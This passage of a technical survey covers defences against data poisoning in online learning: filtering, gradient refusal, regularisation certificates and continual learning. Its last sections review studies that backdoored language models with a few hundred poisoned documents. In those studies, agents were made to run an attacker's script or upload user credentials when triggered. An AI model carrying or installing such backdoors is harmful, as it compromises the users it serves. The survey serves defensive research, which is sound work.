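The poison does stand out along the line from the clean mean to that point. Along this line, the poisoned samples all lie at 10, while almost all clean samples lie between −3 and 3. The variance along the line is 5.7 instead of 1. In general, poison that displaces the average by D adds

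(1 − ε) D² / ε

to the variance in the direction of the displacement. If the learner finds that no direction has a variance above 2, the displacement of the average by a 5% attacker can be at most about 0.24, however many features there are.

This is the idea behind covariance-based filtering. The covariance matrix of the data determines the variance in every direction. The learner works in rounds:

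1. Find the direction with the largest variance.
2. If that variance is not much larger than clean data could produce, stop and report the average.
3. Otherwise, remove samples that lie far out in that direction, using a rule that removes more poison than clean data.
4. Calculate the covariance again and repeat.

### Filtering with limited memory

Until recently, methods of this type had to store the whole dataset. With 10,000 features, a covariance matrix has 100 million entries, and the samples needed to estimate it take up at least as much space. *Streaming Algorithms for High-Dimensional Robust Statistics* (Diakonikolas, Kane and colleagues, 2022) presents algorithms that read each sample only once and, ignoring logarithmic factors, use little more memory than a few samples take up.

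The learner stores the filters instead of the samples. A simple filter is a direction and a cutoff, which take 10,001 numbers to store when there are 10,000 features. But older methods could need about as many rounds as there are features, so storing a filter for each round would again take about 100 million numbers. Diakonikolas and colleagues use a method whose number of rounds grows only with a power of the logarithm of the number of features.

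The learner cannot revisit past samples, so each round uses new ones. Every new sample goes through all the filters found so far, and the survivors behave like draws from a cleaner distribution. The learner uses these survivors to estimate the next direction, which it can do without forming the full covariance matrix. It can start with a random direction and repeatedly multiply it by the covariance matrix, which turns it towards the direction with the largest variance. Each multiplication requires only a running sum over a fresh group of samples. The actual algorithm gives suspicious samples less weight instead of discarding them.

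The final error is of order √ε if the clean variance is at most 1 in every direction, and it does not grow with the number of features. But the method needs on the order of p²/ε samples for p features. With 100 features and an attacker who controls 5% of the stream, that is 200,000 samples before constants and logarithmic factors. The error falls to the order of ε√log(1/ε) if the clean data have a variance of exactly 1 in every direction and extreme values as rarely as Gaussian data. By the same estimate, however, this smaller error requires 4 million samples.

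Diakonikolas and colleagues extend the method to linear and logistic regression by applying it to gradients, again with an error of order √ε. Their attacker can add poisoned samples and suppress clean ones but is oblivious, so the proof does not cover an attacker who observes the filters as they are built and changes the poison in later rounds.

### Refusing the longest gradients

van Erven, Sachs and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Online Convex Optimization in the Presence of Outliers*, make no assumption about where the clean data come from. The learner knows only that at most k of the T rounds are poisoned. It does not know the length G of the longest clean gradient. Their top-k filter works as follows:

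1. Keep a list of the k + 1 largest gradient lengths so far, starting with zeros.
2. When a new gradient arrives, add its length to the list if it is larger than the smallest entry, which it replaces.
3. Refuse the gradient if it is more than twice as long as the smallest entry now on the list. Otherwise, learn from it.

The table follows the filter for k = 2.

| Gradient length | List afterwards | Decision |
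|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1.0, 0, 0 | Refuse |
| 1.2 | 1.2, 1.0, 0 | Refuse |
| 0.9 | 1.2, 1.0, 0.9 | Accept |
| 50 | 50, 1.2, 1.0 | Refuse |
| 1.1 | 50, 1.2, 1.1 | Accept |
| 80 | 80, 50, 1.2 | Refuse |
| 2.0 | 80, 50, 2.0 | Accept |

At most k entries on the list can come from poisoned samples, so at least one is either clean or still zero. The smallest entry therefore never exceeds G, and the learner never accepts a gradient longer than 2G. The factor of 2 limits how much clean data the learner discards. Every refused gradient also enters the list, so after k + 1 refusals in a given range of lengths, the smallest entry is large enough for the filter to accept every gradient in that range.

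Van Erven and colleagues measure success by robust regret, which counts the learner's losses only in the clean rounds and compares them with those of the best fixed model for the same rounds. If the parameters must stay in a region of width D, online gradient descent with this filter has a robust regret of at most

2DG (√T + 2k + √k + 2)

The regret is of order √T + k. The √T term is unavoidable even without poison. The researchers prove that regret of order k is also unavoidable, even if the losses curve upwards everywhere or are independent draws from a fixed distribution.

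In a million rounds, √T is 1,000, so 1,000 poisoned samples, only 0.1% of the stream, hardly change the order of the regret. When the attacker supplies a fixed share ε, the number of poisoned samples k = εT grows in proportion to the stream and soon exceeds √T. For a 5% attacker, the bound is about 0.2 DG per round however long the stream is, compared with a worst possible regret of DG per round.

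Under Huber contamination, the learner must set k slightly above εT because the number of corrupted samples is random and can exceed εT. For a million rounds, ε = 5% and 99% confidence, the formula gives k = 50,712 instead of 50,000. The list then has 50,713 entries, and while the list fills up, the learner refuses the first 50,712 samples, except any with a gradient of zero.

Van Erven and colleagues also identify a case in which the regret per round falls to zero even though a fixed share of the samples are outliers. All gradients are independent draws from one distribution, and the outliers are defined as the longest ones, such as the top 5%. The learner makes a cautiously low estimate of the 95% quantile of gradient length and refuses any gradient longer than that. In a run of a million rounds, this estimate is at about the 70% quantile after 100 gradients and the 93% quantile after 10,000,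 so the filter also refuses many ordinary gradients early on. The result is useful for data with occasional extreme values, but it does not protect against an attacker who sends gradients of ordinary length.

### Parameters without limits and an unknown number of outliers

The bound for the top-k filter depends on the width D of the permitted region. In such a region, even a learner that ignores corruption stays within D of the best model. If each of the k corrupted gradients differs from the true one by at most G, together they add at most kGD to that learner's regret.

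Many models have no limit on their parameters. Zhang and Cutkosky prove that their combination of clipping and a penalty on large parameters can then achieve a regret of order

‖u‖ G (√T + k)

relative to any fixed model u, apart from logarithmic factors, if the learner knows G and k. The distance ‖u‖ from the starting point to the model u takes the place of D. With u at the starting point, the regret stays constant however many gradients the attacker corrupts, so the learner never does much worse than if it had kept its starting model.

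If the learner does not know G, the bound gains a term of order (‖u‖² + G²)k. Zhang and Cutkosky do not know whether this term is necessary. Their rule for raising the threshold stores only a counter, while the top-k filter stores k + 1 lengths. But both methods need k, and when the attacker controls a fixed share of the stream, both bounds grow in proportion to the stream's length.

Barik, Krishna and Tan (2024), in *LEARN*, remove the need to know k. They replace the loss f of each sample with

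−a log(exp(−f/a) + b)

where a and b are positive constants. This loss flattens out when f is large, so the learner gives less weight to samples that it fits badly. With a = 1 and b = 0.1, a sample with a loss of 0 keeps 91% of its gradient, one with a loss of 5 keeps about 6%, and one with a loss of 10 keeps less than a thousandth. The method therefore works like a soft filter.

Barik and colleagues prove a regret bound of order √(VT) + k on clean rounds, for losses that curve upwards everywhere and parameters in a bounded region. They compare the learner with the best model for each individual round, and V is the total distance that model moves from round to round. The bound is therefore hard to use with noisy data. For a learner that estimates a mean, the best model for a round is the sample itself, so V grows in proportion to T and the bound grows as fast as the worst possible regret.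 The constant in the bound also grows exponentially with the largest clean loss divided by a.

### Clean data that the filter refuses

A filter that keeps 90% of clean samples may not keep 90% of every group. If one group makes up 5% of the clean data, the filter can refuse that whole group and still reach 90% overall by accepting about 95% of the rest. The cap on false alarms in Kloft and Laskov's detector has the same limitation. The detector could reject every request from a group that makes up 0.5% of normal traffic and still stay within a 0.5% cap.

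Trimming can also remove a small group of clean samples. If 3% of clean values lie far above the others, a learner that drops the top 10% loses them all, even when nobody is attacking. The learner cannot tell from the values alone whether they are clean, since an attacker with a 3% share could send the same ones.

The exclusion can be permanent. A filter that refuses samples with large losses or gradients prevents the model from learning about a new group, so the model continues to fit that group badly and the filter continues to refuse it. The same happens after a real change in the data. Suppose a learner estimates a mean of 0 and refuses every sample more than 3 away. If the true mean jumps to 10, the learner refuses nearly every sample. A learner that clipped instead of refusing would still reach the new mean, but slowly.

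In *Defending against Poisoning Attacks in Online Learning Settings*, Collinge, Lupu and Munoz Gonzalez (2019) propose judging each sample by its effect on the classifier. They also propose adaptively combining classifiers with different step sizes. Both defences reduced the damage in their experiments.

### Filters fitted on poisoned data

The results for the centroid and slab filters assume that the class averages come from clean data. In the example with one feature, the averages are 2 and −2, and the filter accepts inputs within 1.5 of their class average. Suppose inputs can range from −10 to 10, and 5% of the positive samples used to set up the filter are poisoned and lie at −10. The positive average falls from 2 to 1.4. The filter now accepts positive samples down to −0.1, so the attacker can push the weight in the wrong direction, though only slowly.

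If 20% of the positive samples are poisoned, the average falls to −0.4. The filter then accepts positive samples between −1.9 and 1.1, so it refuses a typical clean sample at 2 and lets the attacker's samples through.

Replacing the class average with a median or trimmed mean would limit this damage. Building the filter from a separate clean dataset would avoid it, but the filter would become outdated as the data change. If the operator updates the filter with accepted samples, the attacker can shift it step by step, in the same way that an attacker shifts the centre of a centroid detector.

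## Regularisation, and guarantees against an attacker who adapts

Regularisation acts on the model's parameters, whereas clipping and filtering act on individual samples. It adds a penalty to the loss that grows with the parameters' distance from a reference point, usually zero, so each update also pulls them slightly towards that point. Designers mostly use it to stop a model from fitting noise in its training data. In a poisoned stream, the same pull means that an attacker has to keep supplying poisoned samples to hold the parameters at the wrong values.

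### A penalised mean

Bose and colleagues introduce their analysis with a learner that estimates a mean and adds the penalty (λ/2)θ² to its usual loss. The regularisation strength λ sets the weight of the penalty. The update becomes

θ ← θ + η(x − θ) − ηλθ

Suppose that the clean samples have mean μ and the attacker always sends z. The average change per sample is then

η × [(1 − ε)μ + εz − (1 + λ)θ]

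and the estimate settles where the bracket equals zero, at a long-run average of

((1 − ε)μ + εz) / (1 + λ)

With μ = 1, z = 10 and ε = 5%, the estimate is 1.45 without a penalty and 1.21 at λ = 0.2. The penalty brings the estimate closer to the true mean of 1, but on clean data it would lower the estimate to 0.83.

The step size η does not appear in the result because it multiplies the attacker's push and both pulls equally. A smaller step size makes the estimate move more slowly and fluctuate less, but around the same average.

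The penalty also doesn't limit the damage if z can be any number. To hold the estimate at 100, the attacker has to set z to about 1,981 without a penalty and about 2,381 at λ = 0.2. Regularisation therefore can't guarantee anything without a limit on the samples or their gradients.

### When the penalty helps the attacker

Suppose the true mean is 1 and a filter accepts only samples within 9 of it, so the attacker can send any value from −8 to 10. The table gives the long-run estimate of the mean when the attacker controls 5% of the stream.

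| λ | Clean data | Attacker sends 10 | Attacker sends −8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.45 | 0.55 |
| 0.2 | 0.83 | 1.21 | 0.46 |
| 0.45 | 0.69 | 1.00 | 0.38 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.28 |

At λ = 0.45, the penalty exactly cancels the upward attack. But an attacker who pushes downwards, in the same direction as the penalty, does more damage as λ increases.

The displacement itself always shrinks, by a factor of 1 + λ. The trouble is the error that the penalty adds on its own. If the filter accepts samples within r of the true mean, the largest error that the attacker can cause in the average estimate is

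(εr + λ|μ|) / (1 + λ)

This is smaller than the unpenalised εr only if |μ| is smaller than εr. In the example εr is 0.45 and μ is 1, so the penalty makes the worst case worse. A designer can gain from a penalty towards zero if they expect answers close to zero, but needs another reference point if they expect answers far from it.

A trusted clean dataset can supply a value to regularise towards. If that value is 0.9 and the penalty has λ = 1, the three estimates become 0.95, 1.18 and 0.73, and the largest error falls from 0.45 to about 0.28. But the penalty also stops the estimate from fully following real changes in the data. If the true mean later moves to 5, the estimate settles at 2.95 even without an attack.

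### A classifier that cannot grow without limit

For linear classifiers, Bose and colleagues use the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − y θ·x), which is zero once the model classifies a sample correctly by a margin of at least 1. They scale all inputs to a length of at most 1 and add the penalty (λ/2)‖θ‖². If a sample falls short of the margin, the update is

θ ← (1 − ηλ)θ + η y x

Otherwise the learner only shrinks its weights, to (1 − ηλ)θ.

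The penalty keeps the length of the weight vector at or below 1/λ. If the vector starts within that limit, each update shrinks it to a length of at most (1 − ηλ)/λ and the new sample adds at most η, so the total is at most 1/λ. For any loss, the same argument gives a limit of τ/λ if the learner clips each sample's gradient at τ before adding the penalty.

This limit is a weak guarantee on its own. At λ = 0.06, the strongest penalty that Bose and colleagues tested, the weights can reach a length of about 17. The loss on a badly misclassified input can then reach about 18, compared with 1 for a model whose weights are all zero.

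Limiting the length of the weight vector also does not constrain its direction. At λ = 1 or above, no sample can exceed the margin, so the long-run weights are the average of yx over the poisoned stream, divided by λ. Doubling λ then halves every weight and leaves the sign of every prediction unchanged. A useful guarantee has to account for how the clean samples counteract the poisoned ones.

### The attack as a decision process

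Bose and colleagues obtain such a guarantee by treating the attack as a Markov decision process, a standard model of repeated decisions with random outcomes. Zhang and colleagues use a similar control problem to plan attacks, but here a poisoned sample reaches the learner only with probability ε. The attacker tries to maximise the average loss over an endless stream, measured on whatever data it chooses. The best strategy depends only on the current state, θ, so remembering the whole history gives the attacker no advantage.

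A linear programme can describe the worst attack. Its unknowns are the fractions of time that the process spends at each combination of parameters and poisoned sample, and it maximises the average loss, which is a weighted sum of these fractions. Linear constraints keep the fractions consistent with the update rule by requiring that, in the steady state, the process enters each region of parameters as often as it leaves it. Because parameters can vary continuously, the programme has infinitely many unknowns, and a computer cannot solve it directly.

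### One function that bounds every attack

The way round this is to look for an upper limit instead of the worst attack. Choose any function V that assigns a number to each possible θ, and calculate

the largest value of: loss(θ) + (expected V after the next update) − V(θ)

over all parameters θ and all permitted poisoned samples. Bose and colleagues prove that no adaptive attacker can achieve a higher average loss than this number, which they call a certificate.

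This holds because changes in V cancel over a long stream. Each step's V is added as the result of one update and subtracted as the start of the next, so only the first and last values remain. If V stays bounded, their contribution per step is negligible. The average loss therefore essentially equals the average of the whole expression, which cannot exceed the expression's largest value.

Every choice of V gives a valid bound, but a poor choice gives a loose one. If V is zero everywhere, the bound is the highest loss of any permitted parameters. A good V is high where the attacker has already moved the model toward its goal, because the clean samples are about to pull the model back from those parameters.

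For the unpenalised mean, the bound can be close to the error that a simple attack achieves. In one example, the step size is 0.01, clean samples have variance 1, and the poison makes up 5% of the stream and lies within 9 of the mean μ. The loss is the squared error (θ − μ)². With V = 91(θ − μ)², the certificate limits the average loss to 0.248. An attacker who always sends μ + 9 achieves an average loss of 0.227, of which 0.203 comes from displacing the estimate by 0.45 on average and the rest from random fluctuation. Even an attacker who adapts to the learner can therefore do at most about 10% better than this simple attack.

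Bose and colleagues also use quadratic functions V, for which a computer can find the best coefficients efficiently. The hinge loss complicates the calculation for classifiers, because each sample either reaches the margin or does not. They therefore bound the two cases for the poisoned sample separately and keep the larger bound. If the poisoned sample reaches the margin, it only shrinks the weights, and on average the learner updates as it would on clean data with step size (1 − ε)η and penalty λ/(1 − ε). If it falls short of the margin, it also pushes the weights directly. For the clean samples, they replace each yes-or-no condition with a range from 0 to 1, which makes the problem solvable but loosens the bound.

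The result has limits that matter for a live system. It concerns the long-run average loss, so it is of little use against an attacker who leaves the model intact most of the time and ruins it briefly, as in accumulative poisoning. It assumes that poison arrives at random, so it doesn't cover bursts. The calculation also requires the clean distribution or a clean sample from it.

### Choosing λ and η on related tasks

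The certificate lets a designer compare settings before deployment. Because the clean distribution of a new stream is usually unknown, Bose and colleagues choose the settings on related tasks for which clean data exist. They look for the values that minimise

clean loss + κ × certificate

on average over those tasks, where κ sets how much robustness counts against accuracy on clean data. The related tasks supply the kind of information that the penalised mean lacked, such as how far from zero the right parameters usually lie. The certificate for a related task does not carry over to the new stream, however. It guides the choice of settings, and a guarantee for the stream itself requires a new calculation with clean data from that stream.

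They tested this on pairs of image classes from three datasets: handwritten digits, clothing and small photographs. For a classifier that separates 1s from 7s, for example, they chose the settings on four other pairs of digits: 4 and 9, 5 and 8, 3 and 8, and 0 and 6. An existing neural network turned each image into a list of features, which they reduced to 30 dimensions. They calculated certificates for attacker shares of 1%, 2%, 3%, 4% and 5%, with five step sizes between 0.00005 and 0.005 and five penalties between 0.003 and 0.06.

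They then ran three attacks against the learners. One takes a single large gradient step to find a harmful sample, another takes several small steps, and the third flips the label of an arbitrary data point. The loss under the most damaging of these attacks is a lower limit on the loss the best attacker could cause, and the certificate is an upper limit. The losses under attack were consistently below the certificates. Bose and colleagues plot the gap but don't state its size.

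A gap can mean that the certificate is too pessimistic or that the attacks are too weak. The experiment does not show which, because its gradient attacks aim at immediate damage, and such greedy attacks can do far less damage than planned ones. The hinge loss is at least 1 on every misclassified input, so a certificate of 0.3 would guarantee an average error rate of at most 30%. A certificate above 1 guarantees nothing about the error rate.

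The learner labelled "No Defense" still has a penalty, with settings that Bose and colleagues chose arbitrarily, according to the graph's caption. The test therefore shows that badly chosen settings can leave a learner vulnerable, but not how much of the improvement comes from regularisation and how much from the step size.

With some of the tested settings, the learner also takes very long to reach the steady state that the certificate describes. The penalty alone shrinks an old contribution to the weights by a fraction ηλ per sample. Halving that contribution takes about 2,300 samples at the largest tested values of η and λ, and about 4.6 million at the smallest.

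### Reward learning on HelpSteer

Bose and colleagues also applied the method to HelpSteer, an open dataset of human ratings of language-model responses. Developers use such ratings to train a reward model, which predicts how good a response is, and then train a language model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. Such ratings often come from ordinary users, and Bose and colleagues warn that poisoned ratings could bias the reward model towards particular political groups or unscientific views.

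Their reward model was a linear model on top of BERT, an older language model that converted each prompt and response into features. They again reduced the features to 30 dimensions, and rescaled the ratings from 0–4 to between −1 and 1. For two attributes, helpfulness and correctness, well-chosen settings had lower certificates than a poor choice, and the attacks confirmed that the poor choice was vulnerable.

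The experiment tests the certificate better than it tests reward learning. The hinge loss is zero only when the rating times the predicted reward is at least 1. A top rating of 1 therefore requires a predicted reward of at least 1, but a weaker rating of 0.5 requires at least 2. A middle rating of 0 only shrinks the model's weights. A practical reward model would use a loss that preserves the order of the ratings, and it would usually be a large neural network rather than a model with 30 weights. Bose and colleagues leave neural networks to future work. They suggest that AI systems could help find better functions V, since such systems have already found similar functions that prove physical systems are stable.

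### Does added noise help?

For the mean, Bose and colleagues test a different defence. The learner adds random noise to each update:

θ ← (1 − η)θ + ηx + η × noise

The noise is Gaussian with mean zero and covariance matrix S, which determines its strength in each direction. The attacker wants to maximise the squared distance between the estimate and the true mean.

In this update, the noise cannot reduce the displacement. The rule is linear, so the estimate is the sum of two parts: what the learner would have had without noise, and the accumulated noise. The accumulated noise averages zero. If the attacker does not react to it, the expected squared error is the error without noise plus

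η × Trace(S) / (2 − η)

where Trace(S) is the total variance of the noise over all dimensions. In the earlier example with a step size of 0.01, noise of variance 1 leaves the displacement at 0.45 and adds 0.005 to the squared error.

Adding noise to the learner increases the worst-case error when the attacker can adapt. An attacker who sees every sample and every state of the learner can work out the noise added so far, subtract it, and carry out the best attack on the learner without noise. This attack causes the same error as it would without noise, plus the variance of the noise. An attacker who sees only the current parameters can do equally well, because the best strategy in a Markov decision process depends only on the current state.

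The paper's formula for the certificate supports this. The covariance S appears only in the term η² Trace(AS), where A contains the coefficients of the quadratic function V. The theorem's conditions require A to be positive, so this term is never negative and the certificate is lowest when S is zero. (One of these conditions is printed with a sign error, which can be corrected from the derivation.) When the designer tunes S, the clean loss also penalises noise, so a search based on these formulas should set S to zero.

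The paper understates that cost. It gives the error on clean data as η² Trace(S), which includes the noise from a single update but omits the noise left over from earlier updates and the variance of the data. At a step size of 0.01, the accumulated noise has about 50 times the variance given by this formula.

However, Bose and colleagues report from their experiment that their noise defence "significantly outperforms training without defense". They estimated means in 20 dimensions with three learners: one without noise, one with equal noise in every direction and one with noise of any shape. They tuned the noise on 10 randomly chosen Gaussian distributions and tested it on 50 others, with various step sizes and attacker shares. ServiceNow, the software company that employed one of the researchers, repeats the claim in its article *Certifying robustness against dynamic data poisoning*.

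The formulas and the reported result cannot both hold for the strongest attack. Bose and colleagues call their simulated attacker "best responding", but it may have fallen short of the best attack, in which case noise might have disrupted it. There may also be an error in the tuning or the simulation. Their code is public, so others can check. Until someone resolves the conflict, the formulas are the better guide, because they cover every attack in this simple setting.

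Differential privacy, which typically combines clipping with noise, limits how much any one person's data can change the distribution of a model's outputs. Bose and colleagues cite earlier work that uses this property to derive guarantees against limited poisoning. The noise makes the poisoned and unpoisoned outputs hard to tell apart, but does not bring the estimate closer to the truth. The protection also weakens as the number of poisoned samples grows, and that number grows with the length of the stream when an attacker controls a fixed share of it.

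### Penalties that protect earlier learning

In the continual learning that Hu and Duan study, the reference point is the previous model. In their simplest case, every task supplies one number yₜ, and the learner's new parameter is

wₜ = (yₜ + H wₜ₋₁) / (1 + H)

where H is the strength of the penalty. This is the ordinary mean update with a step size of 1/(1 + H). A penalty of H = 19, for example, is the same as a step size of 0.05. And since the step size does not change the long-run average, a stronger penalty only slows the attack down.

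Hu and Duan turn this into a proof that also covers penalties that change from task to task. Suppose that the attacker adds the same amount Δ to every task's number. The final error on average is

Δ + c × (starting error − Δ)

where c is the fraction of the starting model that survives all the updates. If c stays above zero, the learner never fully corrects a bad starting point, even without an attack. If c falls to zero, the error tends to Δ.

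In this proof, the attacker can poison every task, and no learner could then succeed without outside information. If the attacker instead poisons a random 5% of the tasks, the same calculation gives a lasting error of 0.05Δ on average for any fixed schedule of penalties under which the effect of the starting point fades away. Other learners could do better. For example, taking the median of all the tasks' numbers would limit the influence of a large Δ. Even without a convergence guarantee, the damage is not unlimited, because the error stays proportional to Δ.

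### How often and how hard the attacker strikes

Hu and Duan classify attacks by the number K of poisoned tasks among T and by a budget M, which limits the average squared size of the changes to a task's data. An attack is frequent if K is a fixed share of T, and infrequent if K stays below a fixed number however large T is. The budget counts as unbounded if it grows at least in proportion to T. The attacker may either shift the data systematically or only add noise that averages to zero.

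| Tasks poisoned | Budget per task | Type of change | Result for penalty-based learners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed share | Bounded | Systematic shift | No guarantee of convergence |
| Fixed share | Unbounded | Shift or noise | No guarantee of convergence |
| Limited number | Unbounded | Shift or noise | Convergence if the learner also checks tasks |
| Fixed share, or all | Bounded | Noise only | Convergence, faster with an adapted penalty |

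When attacks are infrequent, the learner has to find the poisoned tasks. A large change in the model may come from either a poisoned task or a clean task that corrects earlier damage. Hu and Duan's method combines two consecutive updates into a score in which the influence of everything before them cancels out. If the score is unusually high, the learner discards both updates and returns to the older model.

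They prove that the final squared error is at most of order

K² / (δT)

where δ is the accepted probability of a false alarm on clean tasks. Ten poisoned tasks give a K²/T of 1 over 100 tasks and 0.01 over 10,000. But if the attacker controls a fixed share of the tasks, K²/T grows in proportion to T, and the guarantee disappears. The detection threshold in the proof also rises with the square root of T, so larger changes can escape detection in longer sequences.

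In experiments on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the method caught every attack when 10 of 100 tasks contained poison. On CIFAR-100, accuracy stayed close to that of a learner that was not attacked. These attacks were easy to spot, however. In the CIFAR-100 test, the attacker added 10 to each of the 768 features in every poisoned image. Hu and Duan did not test an attacker who knows the threshold and stays just below it.

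When noise is frequent, the learner cannot discard every suspicious task without losing most of its data, so Hu and Duan adapt the penalty instead. Their attacker concentrates on the model's most sensitive direction, usually one the data contain little information about. The defender therefore strengthens the penalty in the most sensitive directions until they are all equally sensitive, and the attacker gains nothing by picking one over another. The error still falls in proportion to 1/T, but a single sensitive direction no longer determines its size.

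In a test on CIFAR-100 where the attacker could poison every task, the model lost less accuracy with this penalty than with elastic weight consolidation (EWC). iCaRL, which stores old examples and trains on them again, did better than EWC when a few tasks contained a large shift, because the stored clean examples limited how much the model changed. It did much worse under frequent noise, which Hu and Duan attribute to its lack of a penalty.

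The convergence proofs assume a simplified setting in which all tasks share the same true parameters, the model is linear and the attacker changes only labels. The CIFAR-100 attack with large shifts changed features instead. The proof that the adapted penalty is faster also assumes that the same directions stay the most vulnerable. Most importantly, it assumes that the noise averages zero given everything the attacker knows, which excludes an attacker who keeps pushing the model in the same direction.

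## Does the share or the number of poisoned samples decide the outcome?

If an attacker controls a share ε of the stream, a centroid detector settles ε/(1 − ε) radii from its starting point, regardless of the stream's length. But large language models have acquired backdoors from 250 poisoned documents that made up less than 0.001% of their training text. The results differ because clean samples correct some kinds of damage but not others.

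### When clean samples undo the damage

When a learner averages all its samples, the share of poisoned samples decides the outcome, because clean samples dilute their effect. Suppose 50 samples are poisoned and each lies 10 above the true mean. They raise the average by 0.5 in a stream of 1,000 samples, but by only 0.0005 in a stream of a million. To raise it by 0.5 in the longer stream, the attacker needs 50,000 poisoned samples, which is the same 5% share.

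Clean samples do not always counteract a backdoor. In the logistic update, the change to each weight is proportional to the value of its feature in the current sample. If the trigger is a made-up word that appears in no clean message, its feature is zero in all of them, so they never change its weight.

Suppose an attacker sends spam containing such a word to a filter and gets it labelled "not spam". The step size is 0.05, the word has a feature value of 1, and clean messages keep the other weights at values that give ordinary spam a score of 3. Each poisoned message lowers the word's weight by 0.05s, where s falls from 0.95 to 0.5 as the attack proceeds. After 79 poisoned messages the weight is −3, and the filter starts to let through spam containing the word. The number of clean messages in between doesn't change this number. The poisoned share only determines how long the attack takes,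 which is about 1,600 messages in total at 5% and 7.9 million at 0.001%.

The share matters again if the word also occurs in clean spam. When the filter is undecided, one correctly labelled message with the word raises the word's weight as much as one poisoned message lowers it. The attacker must then supply more than half of the spam that contains the word, though this may still be a tiny share of the stream.

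Regularisation also makes the share matter, because a penalty shrinks the word's weight at every step, including the steps on clean messages. At a weight of −3, the penalty moves the weight toward zero by 3ηλ per message, while the poison moves it away from zero by εη/2 on average. The attacker can hold the weight there only if ε is at least 6λ, which is 1.8% for λ = 0.003, the smallest penalty that Bose and colleagues tested.

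### 250 documents in models of four sizes

A neural network has no separate weight for each trigger, so clean data might gradually remove a backdoor even without containing the trigger. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They studied pretraining, the long first stage in which a language model learns to predict text, and trained 72 models from scratch with 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions.

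Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by a trigger and several hundred random tokens. The attack was meant to make the model write gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise. Larger models were trained on more clean text, at about 20 tokens per parameter, so the same number of poisoned documents made up a smaller share of their training data.

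| Parameters | Training tokens | 250 documents as a share of tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% |

The attack succeeded at every model size with 250 poisoned documents and failed with 100. Souly and colleagues judged success by the rise in perplexity, which measures how unpredictable the generated text is. A rise of 50 means visibly degraded text, and the successful attacks ended with rises above 200.

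In this comparison, the larger models were also trained on more clean data, so if larger models are easier to poison, that could have hidden some of the clean data's diluting effect. Souly and colleagues cite *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, by Bowen, Murphy and colleagues, as finding that larger models are easier to poison. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) also found that a 7-billion-parameter model needed fewer poisoned examples than a 1.5-billion-parameter one. But Souly and colleagues also trained their two smallest models on half and double the usual amount of text, and this fourfold change in clean data at a fixed model size made little difference.

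The same pattern held for a backdoor that switches the output from English to German. The researchers resumed training Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, and varied the poisoned share between 0.1% and 5%. Success depended on how many poisoned samples the model was trained on. Packing many of them into one batch made each less effective, possibly because the model needs a certain number of separate updates to learn the behaviour.

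In fine-tuning, the shorter training that adapts a finished model, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo needed 50 to 90 poisoned examples to learn the language switch with a success rate above 80%, whether the dataset held 1,000 examples or 100,000. The poisoned share therefore fell a hundredfold with little effect on the number required. Raising the step size sixteenfold had a much larger effect, cutting the number required from 90 to 20.

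In fine-tuning, the number of poisoned examples needed was near-constant, rising only slightly as the dataset grew. Souly and colleagues fitted a formula to their results for Llama 3.1, which they taught to comply with harmful requests after a trigger. For 80% success, the formula gives about 30 poisoned examples in a dataset of 1,000 and 34 in one of 100,000. They warn that other formulas might fit equally well.

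### Clean training after the poison stops

Training on clean data weakened these backdoors after the poisoning stopped. The attack's success rate on Pythia fell slowly during further clean pretraining, at a speed that depended on how the poisoned samples had been arranged. When all the poisoned samples came at the start of Llama's fine-tuning, the success rate fell almost to zero after 100,000 clean examples, regardless of how many poisoned samples there had been.

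Training aimed at the unwanted behaviour worked faster. About 100 examples of German questions with English answers brought the attack's success rate on GPT-3.5 Turbo below 30%, although none contained the trigger. Similar training brought the rate on Pythia close to zero.

Souly and colleagues did not test models above 13 billion parameters, the full training that turns a pretrained model into a commercial assistant, or backdoors that make a model take harmful actions. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) studied the last two in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, then trained them on clean data in three stages to make agents that issue computer commands. The backdoor made an agent download and run an attacker's script.

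The largest model issued the malicious command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of test prompts when the poisoned share was 0.1% and the trigger was an ordinary-looking file path. The figure was 10.5% when the trigger was a string of rare characters. Clean training therefore doesn't reliably remove a backdoor, and how well it works depends heavily on the trigger.

Far smaller amounts of poison gave weak results. In single runs with the rare trigger, the success rate after all the clean training was 20.0% at a share of 0.1%, 0.8% at 0.01% and 1.4% at 0.0005%. Even the smallest share was 2,500 documents, ten times as many as Souly and colleagues needed to make a model produce gibberish. A more complicated behaviour that has to survive further training may need more poison. Hu and colleagues used a corpus of the same size throughout, so the number and the share fell together, and the experiment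 can't separate their effects.

### Varying the two numbers separately

In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) separated the share of poisoned samples from their number in 161 fine-tuning runs on a 4-billion-parameter model. Their backdoor made an agent upload the user's credentials whenever the system date was in 2026. They used between 25 and 3,181 poisoned conversations and between 795 and 3,181 clean ones, and counted a backdoor as installed if it worked on at least 90% of triggered requests.

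No run with fewer than 750 poisoned conversations reached that level, and 750 failed even when they made up 49% of the data. Installation became common at about 1,000. Chance played a large part near this boundary. Four runs with identical data and almost identical training loss ended with success rates between 23% and 99.7%.

The share did affect whether the backdoor stayed hidden. When poisoned conversations did not outnumber clean ones, 31 of 36 backdoored models misbehaved on at most 2% of ordinary requests. When poisoned conversations were the majority, only 7 of 27 met that threshold. Clean conversations teach the model not to upload credentials without the trigger, which makes the attack harder to notice. However, the amount of clean data varied only fourfold, so these results are weaker evidence that the attack needs a constant number of poisoned samples than Souly and colleagues'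 fine-tuning tests, where it varied a hundredfold.

### How a stronger trigger makes up for a smaller share

Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, analyse a case between the average and the made-up word. Clean inputs vary a little in the direction of the trigger, so they do restrain the backdoor. The attacker can compensate for a small share by making the trigger stronger, for instance a brighter mark on an image. Seddik and Seddik calculate the strength α needed for a given success rate:

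- For a linear classifier, α grows in proportion to ε^(−1/2).
- For a model that can also learn a new feature that detects the trigger, α grows in proportion to ε^(−1/4).

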